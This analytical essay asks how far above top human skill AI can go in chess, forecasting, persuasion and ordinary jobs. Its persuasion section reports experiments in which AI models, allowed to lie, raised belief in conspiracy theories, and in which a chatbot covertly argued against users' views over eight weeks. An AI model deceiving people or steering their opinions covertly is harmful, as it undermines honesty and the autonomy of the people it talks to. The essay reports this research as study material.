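Astral Codex Ten puts chess programs' lead over top players at 2.4 pawns, and uses that figure to estimate how much room there might be above human skill in forecasting. The post gives no source for the figure. When programs first overtook people, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the human ahead again. The lead has grown since then, though the third pawn is taking a little longer to gain than the first two did.

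The best data for checking it come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with versions trained to play without some of their pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes a November 2025 event where strong players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela started 31 games without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Every human who won one of these games had an accuracy of at least 97%, as Lichess calculates it, and some humans lost with 90% or more.

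From this and earlier results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at slow time limits a player rated about 2600 would break even when Leela starts without a knight, and one rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook. The project values a knight at about three pawns and a rook at about four, so each pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points. If that rate also holds for smaller handicaps, a player rated about 2720 would break even at 2.4 pawns, and one rated 2840, close to the best in the world, at about 1.8. Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, a forum discussion from October 2025, guessed that top players would break even between two pawns and a knight. So 2.4 pawns is about right for elite players in slow games, and perhaps slightly high for the very best. The evidence is thin, though. Only two of the Jerusalem games were at knight odds, and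 in a slow match at those odds in January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4–3 with one game left, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

The lead is much larger in fast games. With three minutes each and two seconds added per move, Leela played without one of its rooks against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost a match at rook odds 9.5–4.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight, a handicap of about five pawns. Jeffery Xiong was the only titled player to win more games than he lost, 20 to 14 at the slower of the fast time limits. The time limit is part of the task, so no single figure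 describes the machine's lead in chess. A shorter limit leaves more room above human skill.

These results do show that top players are some way below the ceiling. A player who starts a knight ahead has a winning position, so anyone who loses from there must have made mistakes worth at least a knight. This is true even if Leela is far from perfect, since a perfect player with the extra knight would beat it.

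The handicap does not show where the ceiling is. A better program might overcome a larger one, and the slow progress toward a third pawn could be another plateau. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess from Fable, an AI model, that perfect play would be worth three to five pawns against grandmasters, but the blogger could not follow the reasoning behind it.

A larger handicap also doesn't always mean better chess. The grandmaster Sadler observes that in games at odds, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Backward induction would label every move as losing for a side that starts a knight down, so a program that followed only those values would have no basis for choosing moves that set the opponent difficult problems. Leela gets its results by complicating the position until the opponent makes a mistake. The break-even handicap measures people's mistakes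 under that pressure, so a program could raise it by getting better at provoking mistakes without getting closer to perfect play.

The method also needs an agreed unit for the handicap. Go has handicap stones, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses them to chart machines against people, with a warning that the programs ran on very different hardware. Most jobs have no such unit, although an employer could give a person extra time or information until their work was as good as a machine's. Above all, the method needs someone or something that is already better than the best people. Before AlphaGo, no handicap match could have shown that professional Go players had room to improve.

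## Forecasting as a test case

Chess programs showed how much room the best players had to improve only after overtaking them. In forecasting, AI systems have only just caught up with the best people, so the two sides of the debate can still disagree about what will happen next. Forecasting is also a good test of step 2, the claim that skilled people are near the ceiling, because every question eventually gets an answer and anyone can then score the forecasts.

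### The prediction and the score

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident that it would not do so against teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They were unsure how much allowance to make for people's small, well-known weaknesses, such as poor calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, for example, those events happen 70% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no figure for "meaningfully", so if AI had a small lead, it would be debatable whether their prediction had failed.

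Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The score splits neatly into the part that skill can remove and the part that it can't. Suppose the best possible forecast, given everything that anyone could find out, is *q*, and someone forecasts *p*. Their expected score is

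*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error, and (*p* − *q*)² is the headroom. If *q* is 70%, nobody can expect a score below 0.21, and a forecast of 60% adds only 0.01 to that. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the headroom is already tiny for skilled teams. This is hard to test because nobody knows *q*, and we can measure only the total from a forecaster's results.

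The formula also explains why the gaps between good and bad forecasters look small. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper about testing AI forecasters, reports scores from ForecastBench, a standard set of questions. The general public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096.

Detecting a small difference in forecasting skill takes many questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasters with prices on Polymarket, a large betting site, the day before the US midterm elections. Over 16 races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters were ahead either way, but that one race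 could change their score by more than their lead.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs the most direct comparison. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the version that ran from January to April 2026. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom the site picks for their track records and clear explanations, answered 99 questions. They competed against bots, programs that typically search the news and then prompt one or more language models for a probability. Of the 173 bots that entered, Metaculus chose the ten that did best on a separate set of questions, so that it wouldn't pick bots for being lucky on the shared questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, without seeing what the Pros had said.

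This design is fairly close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, since the people were trained and worked as a group. But the questions were broader, including how many cars Tesla would deliver, whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and what petrol would cost in the United States in April.

For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is then

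100 · ln(*p*_bots / *p*_Pros),

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score −9.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval, or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
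| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

An average of −20 means that the Pros typically gave the true outcome about 1.2 times as much probability as the bots did. After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus saw no clear trend in the first four results. The Pros' lead was highly statistically significant at that point (p = 0.00001), but it had nearly disappeared less than a year later.

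The latest figure, from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Metaculus, 1 December 2026), is a lead of 0.26 points per question for the Pros. The lead is far from significant, and its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points, so the data would also fit a clear win for either side. As Metaculus pointed out about the spring result, 99 questions are too few to establish a tie.

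In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and ahead on questions with numerical answers (+3.47), though these samples are small. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Choosing the right bots mattered a great deal. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer entrants would have scored −12.08.

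### Parity with 2024's superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced a similar result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41). So were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values of about 0.15.

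Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, where an AI has the advantage of being able to look up many figures. The other half come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. The institute considers the platform questions a better test of human-like judgement. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on these, the first time any named AI had done so, but the institute warned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

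The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so comparing the two depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable with time. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their questions from prediction platforms had answers by August 2026. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

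Besides the age of the data, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* has a more important objection, that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In practice they discuss questions and revise their answers, and a randomized trial found that teams consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to play down AI's progress, but this objection bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it means ForecastBench doesn't test AI against the kind of team they described. Metaculus does. Good Judgment also argued that the Pros had beaten bots by a wide margin in every Metaculus tournament, but the two 2026 results have made that argument out of date.

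Good Judgment also questions how much forecasting the AI systems do themselves. Entrants on ForecastBench see the market price for each question from a prediction platform, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994). A market price is itself a forecast made by many people, so an AI that repeats it can match the crowd but can't show that better forecasts are possible.

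To test how much the entrants add, Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests. The comparison is a little harsh, because that price was ten days newer than the one the entrants saw. But when ForecastBench's own simple models were given the older price, they would have scored better by submitting it unchanged. Without a price, they did barely better than always answering 50%.

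Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each improved on the market's Brier score by about 0.02. The superforecasters had seen market prices too. Cassi's system therefore seems to add about as much to the market's information as good human forecasters did in 2024. Dominus cautions that a forecast's resemblance to a price doesn't prove that the system copied it.

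### Why parity decides nothing

If people are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI systems should improve until they reach the human level, perhaps go slightly beyond it, and level off. If people are far from the limit, AI systems should reach the human level and keep improving. In both cases, AI and the best people score about the same for a time, and 2026 could fit either case.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, sets out these two possibilities and puts about 70% probability on the second. He expects the answer within a year or two, but it may take longer if the lead is small. With as much variation between questions as in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, a true lead of one point per question would stand out clearly only after about 1,300 questions, or 13 tournaments of that size. A long period of level scores would also be weak evidence of a ceiling, as the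 long plateau in professional Go was.

Other evidence suggests that AI forecasters can still improve. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says he thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, and points out that they still fail for fixable reasons, such as being unable to read some web pages. If a system with such faults already matches the best people, fixing the faults should put it ahead. This is a good argument that AI will pass the human level, but it doesn't show by how much, because the fixes may improve the forecasts very little.

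De Neufville also thinks that human judgement partly substitutes for research that people don't have time to do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Such research reduces the removable error by finding facts that others missed, and should help most on obscure questions that few people have researched.

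Steady profits on prediction markets would be more persuasive than parity, because a system that made them would be beating the crowd's price. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the story. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell people about it, and a trader can profit by being faster or finding neglected markets, without being much better at forecasting elections.

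### Reeves: simple models are nearly as good as markets

Daniel Reeves, the computer scientist behind AGI Friday, expects AI to become only slightly better than the best people at forecasting. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. For a game between two strong teams, he thinks even a superintelligence could do little better than a simple rule that gives the favourite about a 60% chance of winning. He limits this to the next couple of years, however, and says in a footnote that a true superintelligence might change things.

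His evidence is a study that he and three colleagues at Yahoo published when prediction markets were the exciting new technology. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared markets with crude alternatives on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. One of their models for football needs just three numbers:

*P*(home team wins) = 0.58 + (*R*_home − *R*_away)/2.

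Here 0.58 is how often home teams win, and each *R* is the share of a team's last 16 games that it won. If a team that has won 12 of 16 hosts one that has won 8, the model gives the home team a win probability of 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%. The model doesn't use injuries, weather or anything else about the game.

Goel and colleagues then compared forecasts of the final points difference. The Las Vegas betting market's root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight, was 13.3 points. The three-number model was 0.4 points, or 3%, worse, and a contest among football fans was 1% worse than the market. For films, a model that used only the number of screens and web searches was 6% worse than a market at predicting opening-weekend revenue. The researchers concluded that there may be severe limits to prediction, since two or three facts captured nearly all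 the predictive power.

Alexander's first reply is about how to measure the market's advantage. A model that knew only that home teams tend to win was off by 14.5 points. Learning which teams were playing and how good they were removed 0.8 points of that error, and switching to the market's forecast removed another 0.4. The market's advantage was therefore half as large as the gain from knowing the teams and their quality, which makes it seem much larger than the 3% figure does.

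He also thinks that sport is an unusually bad guide to other subjects, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In football and baseball, a market can't improve much on a coin flip. Alexander estimates that the gap between always answering 50% and the best human forecasts is about 0.04 Brier points in sport and 0.13 on Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics. This shows that world events are more predictable than football games, but not that they leave more room for improvement on the best human forecasts. Many of those 0.13 points come from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, on which anyone can beat a 50% forecast.

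Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about sport. When they looked only at games between winning and losing teams, the simple model was off by 13.5 points, only slightly more than the Las Vegas market's 13.2. They also cited research on politics in which corrected opinion polls and a simple model of voters' priorities had beaten an election market at predicting winners. The 2026 midterms offer some newer support. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis that found prediction markets did no better than forecasts from polls and similar indicators for most of the campaign. The markets did better near election day, when the polls were out of date.

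Even so, two methods can score alike because both are close to the best possible score or because both miss the same things. Professional Go players agreed with one another for decades, and KataGo later showed that they shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked for something the market had missed by adding the teams' identities to its forecast, and the error stayed at 13.3 points. That rules out one simple oversight, but a forecaster with much more information, or a much better understanding of the game, might still do better.

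The film market's error was also large, at 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of nearly two (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9). Some of that error must be irreducible, but the study gives no way of telling how much. On ForecastBench, superforecasters beat the market on the 57 questions they answered, with a Brier score that Dominus puts at 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. If that result holds up on a larger sample, market prices are not at the limit of forecasting accuracy.

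### Alexander: three guesses at the limit

Alexander agrees that the best possible forecaster must be somewhat better than today's best but still sometimes wrong, and he tries to estimate how much better. He uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster, who always knows the answer, scores 100. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, at how high AI might go. For one, he assumes that AI will gain as much over people as prediction markets gained over simple models in the 2010 study, which gives a score of 56. For another, he assumes that forecasters are as far from perfect as chess grandmasters seem to be, judging from their handicap matches, which gives about 85.

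The middle anchor is based on Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters who use good tools. The team regularly beats ordinary superforecasters, and its own published record suggests a score of about 50, 15 points above the professionals. Alexander supposes that AI will beat Samotsvety by the same margin, which gives 50 + 15 = 65.

To make the scores meaningful, he imagines a prediction market that stands at 50% on an event that does go on to happen. Skilled people, between the professionals and Samotsvety, set the price. On average, the best possible AI would give the event a higher probability:

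| Anchor | AI's score | Average forecast when the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over people | 85 | 62% |

These averages understate how different the AI's forecasts would look. A well-calibrated AI couldn't assign 56% to every event that happens, because that would require knowing in advance which events will happen. It could, for instance, assign 67% on half of the questions and 33% on the rest. Events that happen would get 67% about two-thirds of the time and 33% otherwise, for an average of 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56. The AI's expected Brier score would be 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 0.22, compared with the market's 0.25. On Metaculus's scale, it would lead by about six points per question, enough to show up within a tournament or two if most questions were this uncertain. Many are less uncertain, so the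 real lead would be smaller.

The middle anchor is extremely rough, however. Alexander notes that Samotsvety's record page is partly an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was a more realistic score in messier conditions. With 40 in the same calculation, the gain shrinks to 5 points and the AI scores 45, which is below the 50 that the first version gave the human team. The chess anchor also depends on the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. Alexander guessed some of the other scores on the scale from quick calculations, increasingly with help from AI.

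A deeper problem with the middle anchor is that the gap between two groups of people shows how much selection, practice and tools have helped so far, not where the limit is. AI might gain less than that, or twice as much. The anchor based on the 2010 study has the same weakness. Alexander makes only modest claims for any of the anchors, and says the answer could be completely different if AI turns out to be much better or worse than past technologies.

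The exercise is still useful because it shows that the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Reeves expects AI to be slightly superhuman, and a move from 50% to 54% might well count as slight. Alexander would be delighted with four points, since people who consult a prediction market usually already know that the answer is somewhere between, say, 55% and 75%. Whether four points would refute Narayanan and Kapoor depends on how much improvement over people their claim allows. Suppose that events that skilled people call 80% likely happen only 70% of the time. Lowering those forecasts to 70% would cut their Brier score by 0.01 without any better understanding of the world. An AI that won only through this kind of correction would have beaten people at calibration, which Narayanan and Kapoor called a minor weakness.

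### What a limit on forecasting would tell us

Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but disagrees with them about almost all other tasks. In AGI Friday, he argues that forecasting is the exception, whereas they think chess is. He expects AI to eventually become vastly better than people at most things, and regards chess, mathematics and programming as early warnings of this. So, as in his Candy Land comparison, AI's failure to pull far ahead in forecasting would be weak evidence about other tasks.

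Reeves's point is persuasive because Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting as an area where they thought chance would limit how much skill could help. If AI levels off just above the best human teams, they will have been right about such areas, but surgeons and engineers don't face the same kind of uncertainty as someone predicting a war. A large and lasting AI lead would be more informative, since they expected almost no room for one. Reeves is readier to accept their other example, persuasion, as a meaningful test.

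## Persuasion as a test case

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be near the limit of skill in both forecasting and persuasion. AI has only just caught up with the best human forecasters, but it is already more persuasive than the experts researchers have tested it against. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". As with forecasting, they were most confident in this prediction for teams of people, and they were unsure how much to allow for people's limited patience.

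The condition about self-interest rules out most of the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an earlier study of dangerous capabilities in language models. In some tests, the researchers only asked listeners whether they now believed a claim, so listeners gave up nothing by agreeing. In others, listeners could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests reveal little about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

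Asking listeners for a larger sacrifice could shrink AI's lead or enlarge it, depending on whether the lead is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose people agree when the push they feel exceeds the sacrifice, and the push varies between listeners along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average push is 0 for a human persuader and 0.5 for an AI. If the sacrifice is 1, the human persuades 16% of listeners and the AI 31%. If it is 3, they persuade 0.13% and 0.62%. The lead falls from 15 percentage points to half a point, but the AI now succeeds more than four times as often as the human, instead of about twice as often. A fraudster who contacts a million people would care about the ratio. In reality, people may also think harder about requests for larger sacrifices, which could weaken either persuader.

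### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders. The researchers, most of them at Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, recruited 6,923 listeners online. In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. Listeners weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the shift in average agreement compared with a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

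| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, more than the 3.6 points by which they beat the ordinary workers. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments.

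If the researchers had tested only people, the debaters might have seemed to be at the ceiling, because their individual results varied no more than chance would produce. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could check what the AI would have said at any point. Professional Go players improved after they began to learn from programs, but the debaters gained only one point, which was not statistically significant. AI's lead within each experiment fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table pools three experiments.)

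These results show that it is possible to beat expert humans at this task by at least four or five points. They don't show how much larger the lead could get, though no one can move a listener past 100 on the scale. AI's lead was 8.7 points among listeners who started out fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who already tended to agree, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move.

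AI's lead also shrank over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, reducing AI's lead from 5.6 points to 1.5.

### Does giving away a pound count?

The fourth experiment measured actual donations. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the firm had worked for from 2016 to 2023. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The gap of 14.7 pence has a margin of error of about three pence. The ratio is less certain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from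 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

The AI persuaded people to act against their own interest only in the narrow sense that a donor ends up with less money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of evidence when the sum was £20, and £1 is a much weaker test. AppcoUK's real campaigns for the charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) also doubts that results from fractions of a pound carry over to ordinary donations. The AI's effect on giving was temporary. When the listeners received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it.

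Results about opinions can't fill the gap. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions. But the conversations that changed people's views most were not reliably the ones that made them act, and presenting many facts worked less well for changing actions than for changing opinions. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the signer may well benefit if it succeeds.

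Getting people to harm themselves would often require deceiving them, and there is better evidence about deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie substantially raised belief when arguing for the theories and substantially lowered it when arguing against them. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners could barely tell when a partner made things up. So AI doesn't seem to need the truth to persuade people. That removes one reason to expect it to fail when an honest account would put the listener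 off, but believing a false theory during a survey is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

Neither side has tested the prediction directly, and an ethical test would be hard to design because testing it would mean trying to get people to hurt themselves. Without a direct test, the prediction is hard to refute, but Narayanan and Kapoor also lack evidence that skilled people are near the limit. They don't appear to have replied to these experiments. In September 2025, they said they were expanding their essay into a book, due in 2027.

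### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had agreed to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

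The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Those 21 points aren't comparable with the roughly 13 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' work, which used a 100-point scale of agreement. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

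The experiment is good evidence about the effect of covert persuasion but poor evidence about skill ceilings. No human persuader took part, so it can't show whether a person would have done better or worse. The effect may also be small because the subject rarely came up, even if the chatbot argued well when it did.

Real campaigns run into the same difficulty. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift among all the voters texted would have been about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. That is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an advertisement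 isn't a conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

Human canvassers also have to get people to listen, so the need for attention limits what persuasion can achieve but doesn't show that AI is no better at it than humans. Whether getting attention is part of the task depends on how persuasion is defined. Linch defines it to include capturing attention, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe, and guesses that AI is between the median person and the median professional. On that definition, the best human persuaders are still ahead, and the experiments cover only a small part of what they do.

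### Better arguments or more of them?

AI's advantage in conversation seems to come mainly from how much it can say. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of 1.7). The limited AI still sent more messages, 6.4 on average against 4.7, so the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per message.

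The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and people.

*Just the Facts* (2026), on conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, supports the view that facts matter for persuasion but seems to cast doubt on the view that more of them persuade better. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. An AI that kept its replies short wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but was not detectably less persuasive. The two findings may still be compatible. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis assumes, then cutting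 claims from 26 to 18 should reduce persuasion about a third as much as cutting them from 37 to 12. That reduction would be about 1.5 points, too small to detect in a comparison with a margin of error of about four points.

Some of the AI's advantage may come from listeners' beliefs about what they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners didn't know what they were talking to, but many could have guessed from instant 300-word replies. They rated the slower, briefer AI as more human. The limits on speed and length may therefore have weakened the AI partly by making listeners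 more willing to argue. If so, a person who passed for an AI might gain some of the same advantage.

The source of the AI's advantage matters less to the claim about ceilings than it may seem, because the rules of these conversations allowed long, fast replies. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed matters in few real tasks, but it mattered a great deal in persuasion by text. The evidence is consistent with the AI's individual arguments being no better than a champion's, but, as in forecasting, a tie wouldn't show that either side is near the ceiling.

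The experiments also didn't test teams of people with simple tools, the opponents that Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident could keep up with AI. The debaters worked alone during the conversations, couldn't paste in text, and couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A team with a file of prepared paragraphs could send far more facts per minute, and might close much of the gap without any AI.

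## Ordinary jobs: how much better can the work be done?

Few people earn a living by forecasting elections or persuading strangers, so step 2, the claim that skilled people are near the ceiling, needs testing on ordinary work. Jobs are harder to study than games. Accountancy has no known perfect solution to compare people against, as checkers does, and no machine has competed against an accountant who was given a head start. But researchers have measured how much workers differ from one another and how AI systems compare with professionals on the same work.

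### How much workers differ

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) reports that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19% of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Complexity here means how much information the worker has to process. Sales jobs, treated separately, had considerably larger spreads.

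These figures include two corrections that earlier studies had left out. Errors in measuring output make workers seem to differ more than they do, so Hunter and colleagues reduced the spread. Hiring narrows the spread, because employers turn away many of the people who would have done worst, so the researchers increased it to compensate. The results therefore describe something closer to a pool of applicants than to the people already in a job.

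If output follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people produces about 1.5 times the average in a simple job, 1.8 times in a medium one and 2.2 times in a complex one. These figures are rough, because in complex jobs, where the standard deviation is 48%, a bell curve would also give about 2% of workers a negative output. The real distribution in those jobs is probably lopsided.

Whether "skilled people" are near the ceiling therefore depends on which people the skeptic means. Even if the best of the 100 have reached it, a machine that equalled them would more than double the average worker's output in a complex job. Such a machine would add little only if ordinary workers were near the ceiling too, which these figures make unlikely for complex work.

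Simple jobs seem to leave less room for better work. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012), a study of personality and job performance, found that having more of a useful trait stops helping beyond some point, which comes sooner in simple jobs than in complex ones. A conscientious filing clerk and an extremely conscientious one may both put every file in the right place.

### Does ability stop paying at the top?

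Greater ability seems to keep helping even among the ablest people. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the popular idea that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of 100 or 120, and found no threshold above which higher scores stopped being useful. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability measured in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Most of the relationships were either linear or close to zero, and allowing for a curve explained on average only 0.1% more of the variation between people.

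That average is strong evidence that ability doesn't stop mattering at a low threshold, but weak evidence about whether this holds at the very top. Suppose ability explains a quarter of the variation in some outcome, but makes no difference above an IQ of 100. A model that included the plateau would explain nearly 7 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line would. If the plateau began at 130 instead, the gain would be about 0.1 percentage points, because only 2.3% of people score that high.

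*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military service. Ability and pay rose together over most of the range, but average ability levelled off above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. The study found a weaker plateau for occupational prestige. Among high-status occupations such as medicine, law, accountancy and politics, for example, cognitive ability has no relation to how prestigious the job is (Linköping University, 2023).

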